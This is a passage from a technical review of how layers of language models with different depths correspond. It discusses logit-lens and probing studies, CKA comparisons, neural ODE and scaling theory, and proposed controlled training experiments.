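Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied four models with a version of the logit lens that first applies a fitted map to each layer. Function words and punctuation became the top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models finished processing early in those cases, because a common word is the default prediction before a model has done much computation, and when the right answer is "the", that default may already be correct. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the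 top prediction for more than 75% of texts, compared with about a third at the last layer.

One patching experiment took the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia 6.9B processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the insertion was in the later layers. The set of possible answers is therefore fixed partway through the model, and the remaining layers select one of them.

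These results conflict less than they seem to, because Csordás and colleagues mainly tested which layers influence later tokens, while Gupta and colleagues tested at which layer the current answer becomes readable. Layers matched across the lower halves of two models may therefore still correspond on both easy and hard prompts, even if the answer becomes readable at different depths in the later layers.

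### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested abstraction with very short texts. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, his probes most easily detected properties of a single object (whether an apple is edible) in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects (whether a church and an organ are related) in layers 8 to 12, and whether four objects form a valid analogy in layers 10 to 15. This is evidence that abstraction rises gradually over the lower half of the model.

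He then added about 100 words of filler after each text and probed the last filler word. The probes could still detect whether two objects mentioned at the start were related, but they worked best in deeper layers than before. Deep layers evidently also carry simple facts from earlier in the text, so the information in deeper layers isn't always more abstract.

In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, both relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the stream. The stream can carry forward what earlier layers wrote, so it may still hold the information where these additions dip. The datasets had only sixty word pairs and fifty analogies, but the peaks recurred in four experiments. They also appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek V2.5, which routes each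 token through only some of its feed-forward parts.

The large Llama's two peaks make it hard to choose between the rules. By relative depth, layers 8 to 12 of the small Llama correspond to layers 23 to 34 of the large one, almost exactly the second peak. Counting from the bottom, they correspond to layers 8 to 12, just below the first peak. Which rule fits better depends on which peak is the true counterpart, and a probe for related objects might work at both peaks.

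### New computation or smaller steps

If a deeper model used its extra layers for new levels of abstraction, its early layers should match those of a shallower model one to one, with the extra layers coming after them. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* by measuring the angle by which each layer rotates a token's vector.

In Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers each turned the vectors by close to 90 degrees. The layers in between turned them much less, by about 26 degrees each in Pythia 410M, and this angle was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. Like the linear-map experiment by Csordás and colleagues, this suggests that deeper models take smaller steps rather than add new stages.

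Layers could take smaller steps along one smooth path, or many similar layers could each make a noisy correction whose errors average out. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues favour averaging, partly because updates from neighbouring layers point in nearly unrelated directions. They also fitted data from about 200 models in the Chinchilla scaling study and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as 1/depth, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account doesn't explain why the layers come to behave alike.

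As with the linear maps, the average change could be small even if a few directions carry new computation. But if the middle layers mostly make similar corrections, about half of those corrections are done halfway through the middle of any model. That would make matches there roughly proportional. It would also make neighbouring layers nearly interchangeable, as the swapping experiments found.

### Where the landmarks fall

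Some layer numbers in this table are approximate, because they are read from plots or converted from a stated fraction of depth.

| Landmark | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces become words | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 1 | 0.03 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Properties of one object | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 | Bogdan |
| Relations between two objects | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 | Bogdan |
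| Relations, first peak | Llama 3.3 70B (80) | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 | Bogdan |
| Relations, second peak | Llama 3.3 70B (80) | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 | Bogdan |
| High-dimensional phase | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B (32) | 6 or 7–20 | 0.19–0.63 | Cheng and colleagues |
| High-dimensional phase | OPT 6.7B (32) | 17–23 | 0.53–0.72 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Updates shrink and change sign | Llama 3.1 70B (80) | 40 | 0.5 | Csordás and colleagues |
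| Tokens' information combined | Qwen 3 32B (64) | 40 | 0.63 | Csordás and colleagues |
| Most token-promoting neurons | GPT-2 small (12) | 10 | 0.85 | Lad and colleagues |
| Most token-promoting neurons | GPT-2 XL (48) | 41 | 0.85 | Lad and colleagues |

Few of these rows measure the same landmark in models of different depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, did so for Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They recorded where the average cosine between updates and the stream turns positive, and where the logit lens's five top tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. These are the results for the instruction-tuned versions on school maths problems:

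| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Relative depth | Layers above | Final tokens appear | Relative depth | Layers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 21 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 21 | 0.75 | 7 | 27 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 33 | 0.69 | 15 | 46 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 47 | 0.73 | 17 | 61 | 0.95 | 3 |

The layer where the sign changes is predicted much better by relative depth than by counting layers from the bottom or the top. The final tokens appear one to four layers from the top whatever the model's depth, so for them counting from the top works at least as well as relative depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. On everyday-language questions, the sign changed at layer 28 instead of 33 in the 14B model, so a difference of a few layers between models means little.

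Comparing families is harder. Llama 3.1 70B changes at about half its depth and Qwen 2.5 32B at about 0.7 of its depth, which would match layer 40 of Llama with layer 47 of Qwen instead of layer 32. But Hu and colleagues also describe their change as near the middle, although their figures put it well above the middle. The "middle" that Csordás and colleagues read from their plots may be just as imprecise. Only the same calculation on both families would show whether they change at different relative depths.

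The evidence on what layers do therefore supports the order of the geometric matches and, within a family, their rough proportion through the middle layers. At the two ends, it favours an uneven stretch, where some jobs take about the same number of layers in any model. The departure from strict proportion could be small. Suppose a 32-layer and an 80-layer model each spend two layers at the bottom and two at the top on fixed jobs, and spread their other work evenly over the remaining layers. Layer 2 of the smaller model then matches layer 2 of the larger, whereas strict proportion would match it to layer 5. Layer 8 matches layer 18 instead of 20, and layer 15 matches layer 37, almost exactly as under strict proportion.

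Fixed ends of this size can't produce the one-to-one match over 15 to 20 layers that Wolfram and Schein describe. Among the functional landmarks, only Bogdan's first peak suggests such a large departure from proportional depth. OPT's late phase suggests that some models depart from it in their own way. Someone moving a probe to an unfamiliar model could therefore first measure the model's intrinsic dimension at each layer to see where it peaks.

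## Why matching depths might arise: theory and controlled training

Layers could correspond in order for several reasons, and the reason affects how much we can infer from a match. If the order comes only from the transformer architecture, nearly any two transformers will show it, whether or not they process text in similar ways. If it comes from what the task requires, matched layers should hold similar intermediate results. The table compares three explanations for the order with a fourth mechanism that would produce no order.

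| Mechanism | Same order? | Equal relative depth? | Do middle layers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input and output, joined by small steps | Yes | Only if both models change at the same pace | Not necessarily |
| A smooth process divided into layers | Yes, if both models follow the same process | Yes, between shallow and deep versions of one process | Yes, on the same condition |
| A hard task with few solutions | Yes | Not specified | Yes, at least up to a linear map |
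| Training noise in deep linear networks | No | No | Yes, but every layer agrees with every other |

### Shared ends and small steps

The simplest explanation is that all language models have the same kind of input and output. The first layer receives tokens, the last has to support a prediction of the next token, and most layers in between change the residual stream only a little. Early layers therefore stay close to a common starting point and late layers to a common end point, even if the models process text differently in between.

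A small calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the table of similarities among texts at each layer is a mixture, with weight 1 − s on the similarities at the input and weight s on those at the output. If the input and output similarities are unrelated and equally strong, the CKA between a layer with mixture s in one model and a layer with mixture t in the other is

[(1 − s)(1 − t) + st] / √([(1 − s)² + s²] · [(1 − t)² + t²]).

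The similarity is 1 whenever s = t, but only 0.6 when s is 0.25 and t is 0.75. The similarity matrix therefore has a perfect diagonal even though neither model has any intermediate stage. However, s and t measure progress from input to output, not relative depth. Shared ends therefore predict that matching layers come in the same order in both models, but not that they lie at the same relative depth. For example, matching layers lie at different relative depths if one model progresses evenly and the other makes most of its progress in its upper half.

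The diagonal can also break in the middle if each model's middle layers have enough content that the other model lacks. Once this private content makes up more than half of the squared size of the similarity table, the halfway layer of one model resembles either end of the other model more than it resembles the other's halfway layer. A diagonal that continues through the middle is therefore evidence that private content doesn't dominate there.

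In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found that within a single transformer, an input's vectors at two layers point in more similar directions the closer the layers are. They also proved this, assuming that training makes the network carry each input along a straight line. As a point moves along a straight line, its direction from the origin keeps turning the same way, so its angle to the end point keeps shrinking.

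Language models don't seem to meet that assumption. On a straight line, successive updates would be parallel, but in Pythia they point in nearly unrelated directions. The conclusion may hold anyway, because layers that follow a random walk are also ordered. If every layer adds an independent random update with the same length as the embedding, the cosine between layers j and k (with j below k) is about √((j + 1)/(k + 1)), which falls as k moves away from j. An untrained network can therefore have ordered layers too.

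Residual connections don't guarantee a diagonal. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four image models that differed in design and training task, using the same neighbour-rank measure as Cheng and colleagues. Early, middle and late layers generally matched their counterparts in the other models. The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel. Its layers were so alike that a given layer of another model predicted all of them about equally well.

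The shared-ends explanation can account for this exception. The next pixel usually has nearly the same colour as the current one, so iGPT may need similar geometries at its input and output. The next word is usually quite different from the current word, so a language model has to change its representations more between input and output. On this view, the diagonal depends on the task as well as the residual connections.

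### Relative depth as time

Relative depth becomes a natural coordinate if a network's layers are small steps along one smooth path. Suppose each of L layers computes

h(k + 1) = h(k) + (1/L) · f(h(k), k/L),

where f gives the update for a vector at a given relative depth and varies smoothly with both. Now treat relative depth s as time, and let H(s) be the continuous path that starts at the same embedding and always moves at rate f(H, s). Such a model is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

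In a step of length 1/L, the layer assumes that the rate stays constant, which causes an error of order 1/L². A smooth f can also enlarge any existing gap g between the network and the path, but only by a factor of about 1 + K/L for some constant K. So

g(k + 1) ≤ (1 + K/L) · g(k) + C/L².

Over L layers, the growth factors multiply to at most e^K, and the L new errors add up to order 1/L. Layer k therefore lies within order 1/L of H(k/L). For example, layer 8 of a 32-layer network and layer 20 of an 80-layer network with the same f both approximate H(0.25).

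This derivation assumes that updates shrink as 1/L, that neighbouring layers have nearly the same weights, and that both networks share f. In *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that training can preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers. They initialised every layer with the same random input weights and with output weights of zero. After any fixed training time, neighbouring layers' weights still differed by at most a constant divided by L, and each hidden layer converged to the path at its relative depth.

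The theorem covers networks without attention, trained in the limit of infinitely small steps. Its constant also grows exponentially with training time, so the theorem may apply to a long training run only if the network is enormously deep.

For models from different developers, the most doubtful assumption is that they share the same f. Two such models may follow the same path at different speeds. Suppose model B reaches at relative depth s the point that model A reaches at s². B's path is just as smooth, but its halfway layer matches the layer a quarter of the way up A. Smoothness therefore supports proportional matching between shallow and deep versions of one model. Between models that move along the path at different speeds, it supports only the claim that matching layers come in the same order.

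### How large the steps are

When weights are independent between layers, the natural size for each update in a network of L layers is 1/√L, because the updates then add up to a total of constant size. Independent updates of size 1/L would add up to only about 1/√L, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves that the limit under 1/√L scaling is a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with a random push at every moment. Relative depth still measures how far along the path a layer is, but two networks with separate random weights follow different paths.

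Trained networks may fit neither picture. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured how trained weights change as networks get deeper. They found signs of a different ODE, a stochastic equation, or neither, depending on details such as the smoothness of the nonlinear function.

Engineers have tested both factors, 1/L and 1/√L, in language models so they can tune the learning rate on a shallow model and reuse it on a deep one. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with a factor of 1/L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports the same result for GPT-2-style models. Its proposed explanation is that the theory behind 1/√L applies when each residual branch contains a single weight matrix,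 but a transformer's branches contain several.

These results suggest that models of different depths can train similarly under 1/L scaling. Neither study tested whether layers at the same relative depth have the same activations. The standard setup that Dey and colleagues used as a baseline has no depth factor, so the derivation doesn't directly apply to models trained that way.

Without this factor, and if the initial weights don't depend on depth either, nothing in the first eight layers of an untrained model depends on how many layers follow. Layer 8 of an untrained 80-layer model is then statistically identical to layer 8 of an untrained 32-layer model of the same width, so any match between the two models should be by layer number, counted from the bottom. If trained models instead match by fraction of total depth, as Csordás and colleagues found for two Qwen models, training probably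 spread the computation over the available layers.

### One smooth path or many similar corrections

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the smooth-path idea by training small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer teacher. The students had 6 to 48 layers and were otherwise alike. One version of the teacher had the same weights in every layer, which produces a smooth path, and the other had independent weights in each layer, which produces something like a random walk.

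The loss falls with depth at a different rate in each case. If a student follows a smooth path, each of its L layers makes an error of order 1/L². Independent errors add up to order √L/L², and since the loss grows with the square of the total error, it falls as 1/L³. If the layers instead make similar noisy corrections, each contributes an error of order 1/L, so the total is of order √L/L and the loss falls as 1/L.

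The students matched both predictions once training had converged. Language models have losses that fall roughly as 1/L, so they look more like the students of the random-walk teacher. But a poorly trained student of the smooth teacher also gave a loss near 1/L, so we can't tell from the loss alone which teacher's students language models resemble.

Proportional matching could hold without smoothness if layers form groups that each do one job. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that adding depth enlarges every group in proportion. To illustrate such groups, they corrupted the name "The Space Needle" in a prompt to Pythia 12B and restored activations one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Those that did fell into an earlier and a later group of layers. If all groups grow at the same rate, their boundaries stay at the same relative depth, so matches would be proportional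 between groups but unstable within them.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

A third explanation is that a hard task can be solved in only a few ways, so separately trained models have to arrive at similar intermediate steps. *Contravariance Theory* turns this idea into theorems. The central theorem says that, under certain conditions, if the final layers of two networks agree up to a linear map plus a constant, each layer below must agree too.

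Different networks can have matching hidden units because the task requires them. Suppose a network with one hidden layer must output a line whose slope changes at x = 1 and again at x = 3. Each ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so it adds one change of slope. Any network that solves the task with only two such units must place one change at 1 and the other at 3, so the hidden units of all such networks match.

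The network must have no redundant units. A third unit could add a change of slope that a fourth cancels, and another network need not include that pair. Yamins and Nayebi call networks without such redundancy minimal, and leave open whether trained networks are minimal. Language models probably aren't, since Lad and colleagues could delete most layers one at a time with little effect on accuracy.

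The version for approximate agreement also weakens quickly with depth, because its bound on the share of mismatched units is multiplied at every layer by the square of an amplification factor. If each layer can amplify a mismatch by a factor of 1.2, the bound grows about 80,000-fold over 31 layers, so even close agreement at the output would not guarantee any agreement near the input.

For transformers, the theory predicts that residual streams match only up to a linear map, while individual units match inside the feed-forward parts. The first prediction fits studies that found more similarity between middle layers with fitted maps than with distance-based scores. The second fits less well with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that few neurons match even between separately trained copies of GPT-2.

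The theory explains little about whether layers correspond at the same proportion of total depth. Its main theorem compares networks of equal depth, and in depth warping, researchers choose the layers. A hard task might require certain results to come before others, but it doesn't determine how many layers each result takes.

### When every layer matches every other

Two models can agree strongly without producing a diagonal in their CKA matrix. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of trainable matrices with no nonlinear step. They prove that every layer of one such network has the same geometry as every layer of another, up to overall scale, even if the networks differ in depth and width. A CKA matrix comparing the two would therefore contain only ones.

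The cause is the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small sample of the data. Many sets of matrices have the same product and fit the data equally well. The noise pushes training towards the set with the smallest gradients on individual examples, which requires a particular balance between the layers.

Suppose the network has to strengthen one direction by a factor of 9 and leave another unchanged, and that inputs and noise are spread evenly. Up to overall scale, the first and last layers then each strengthen the first direction by a factor of 3, and the layers between them only rotate the vectors. Every hidden layer therefore has the same geometry, and adding layers adds rotations.

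The theorem needs all of these conditions:

- The network is linear, apart from fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable part, and wide enough for the task.
- Its errors at the end of training are random noise that doesn't depend on the input.
- Training reaches the best possible fit, with a vanishingly small learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights).
- Both networks learn the same target from the same underlying data, though each may receive the inputs in its own invertible recoding.

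*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which first stated the result, reports an experiment that agrees with it. Two deep linear networks trained on differently scrambled images of handwritten digits came to match at every pair of layers.

Language models don't meet most of these conditions. They are nonlinear, their developers commonly use weight decay, and their errors depend on the text because some words are harder to predict than others. Ziyin and Chuang also show that the result still holds when the inputs are recoded but no longer holds when the outputs are, and models with different tokenizers encode both differently.

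One of the exceptions produces the proportional pattern that the main theorem rules out. With weight decay and no gradient noise, every layer of a linear network strengthens a given direction by the same factor. If a network of D layers strengthens the direction by a factor of v in total, the first i layers together strengthen it by v^(i/D). When v is 16, the direction has been strengthened by a factor of 4 after layer 2 of a four-layer network and after layer 4 of an eight-layer network. Given the same inputs and target, the two networks match exactly at equal relative depth.

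So in linear networks, whether layers match at proportional depths or show no order can depend on how training selects among equally good solutions. Real models have nonlinear layers and train with both noise and weight decay, so neither result carries over directly. But any explanation of the diagonal has to account for why layers within one model differ, as well as why models agree.

### Changing width and depth in image networks

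The classic controlled comparison, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), varied the width and depth of residual image networks separately. It trained ten copies of each configuration from different random starts and compared layers with CKA. In the smaller networks, corresponding layers sat at broadly the same relative depth.

The design of these networks makes that result less surprising. Each network has three stages that work at successively lower image resolution, and the deeper versions add the same number of layers to each stage, so the stage boundaries stay one third and two thirds of the way up at any depth. Transformers don't have these fixed stages, so the result is only weak support for proportional matching in language models.

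The pattern broke down in networks that were large relative to their training data. Many consecutive layers developed nearly the same geometry, which appeared as a bright block in the matrix of similarities between a network's layers. These blocks did not match between copies of a network that differed only in their random initialization. A smaller network trained on less data also developed blocks, so capacity relative to the data seems to matter more than absolute size.

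Inside a block, a single direction accounted for most of the variance and stayed almost unchanged from layer to layer. Removing that direction nearly eliminated the block. The dominant directions in some transformers' middle layers could disrupt CKA matches in the same way.

### Changing only the random start

Two language models with the same data, tokenizer and design that differ only in their random initial weights should match layer for layer if any models do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests this with two copies of BERT-base. Layer 7 of one copy was closer by CKA to layer 7 of the other than to layer 4 or 10 of its own network. But the same layer in two copies could be further apart than two distant layers of one copy when measured by PWCCA, a score based on correlations between the layers' directions.

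Comparing copies of a model with equal depth can't show whether layers correspond by proportional depth. It also can't distinguish between the explanations for why depths match, because the copies have the same kind of input and output, perform the same task and divide the computation across their layers in the same way.

Researchers also use the same setup to judge similarity scores. *ContraSim* (2023) describes the benchmark, which goes back to Kornblith and colleagues and counts how often a layer's best match is the same-numbered layer of the other copy. This is reasonable, but it favors scores that find diagonals, so a diagonal between two copies partly reflects how the score was chosen. Diagonals between different families are more informative because the benchmark didn't include such pairs.

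*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models with three random seeds on 10 billion tokens each. The pattern of CKA between a model's own layers was nearly the same for every seed. We would expect this if same-numbered layers correspond, but it doesn't prove that they do. Two models could each change gradually from layer to layer, and so have the same internal pattern, while arranging texts quite differently.

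*PolyPythias* (2025) releases ten training runs at each of five model sizes, which makes larger tests possible. Comparing runs of the same size would show how much the best-matching layer varies by chance.

### Changing only the depth

Pythia and Qwen models of different sizes vary in width as well as depth, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained students that differ only in depth, but they compared the students' losses and update sizes, not their layers. The transformers that Dey and colleagues trained with 2 to 128 layers would be better for testing how layers correspond. Scoring every layer of the shallow ones against every layer of the deep ones would show whether early layers match one to one or proportionally when nothing else changes.

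Another option is to insert layers into a trained model, so that the correct match is known at the start. Suppose we add 16 layers after layer 16 of a 32-layer model, and they initially add nothing to the residual stream. The outputs of layers 17 to 32 in the new model are then identical to the output of the old layer 16, and the old layer 17 becomes layer 33. If further training left this uneven match in place, correspondence would depend on a model's history. If the match drifted towards equal relative depth, that would be good evidence that training tends to produce an even spread.

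Two networks with identical outputs don't necessarily have matching layers. One might contain two extra layers that each change the vectors considerably but cancel each other's effect. *Contravariance Theory* considers this case and excludes most such layers by requiring networks to be minimal, but a language model with redundancy could contain them.

### Leaving layers untrained

Tests with untrained layers show how much of the agreement between models comes from their design. Murphy and Brostow gave the layers of ten models new random weights but kept each model's trained unembedding matrix. The CKA between the models' word directions was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for fully trained models. Most of the agreement on this measure therefore doesn't require trained layers.

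Residual connections explain why. They carry the residual stream through even random layers, so a word's direction at an early layer stays close to its direction in the unembedding matrix. The unembedding matrices alone score 0.64, so random layers slightly obscure the existing agreement and trained layers add to it. Training has a larger effect on a version of the score that also accounts for how activations vary. This version reached 0.91 in late layers of trained models, but only 0.54 when Murphy and Brostow kept the activations and replaced the effect of the later layers with that of random ones.

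The experiment suggests that residual connections play a large role in how strongly models agree, and that training contributes further. It doesn't test whether random layers match in order. The models with random layers also weren't fully untrained, because their unembedding already encoded which words are related from training.

Other controls suggest that training causes at least some of the depth pattern. Cheng and colleagues found no high-dimensional phase in untrained models, and Lan and colleagues found hardly any matching features after randomising all of a Pythia model except its embeddings. Shared inputs and outputs, along with small changes between layers, may therefore produce a rough order, with training adding more specific patterns such as the high-dimensional phase.

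### Controls for models from different developers

Llama and Qwen differ in data, tokenizer, design and training recipe, so a weak or shifted match between their layers could come from any of these differences. The cause of a strong match is also unclear, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar designs.

The most useful missing control is to recompute Wolfram and Schein's full matrices with random layer weights, once with the trained embeddings and once without. This would take little compute. If the diagonal remained, residual connections would explain much of it. If layers matched by their number from the bottom in random models but by relative depth in trained ones, training would be responsible for the proportional match.

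Separating the other causes requires new training runs. One could train a 16-layer and a 48-layer model of equal width on the same text with the same tokenizer, then repeat the pair with only the tokenizer, only the text, or only the design changed. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba already comes close to changing only the design. Changing the tokenizer would be especially useful because it affects both ends of the model. This would test how much of the order depends on shared input and output, and how much remains in the middle layers when the ends differ.
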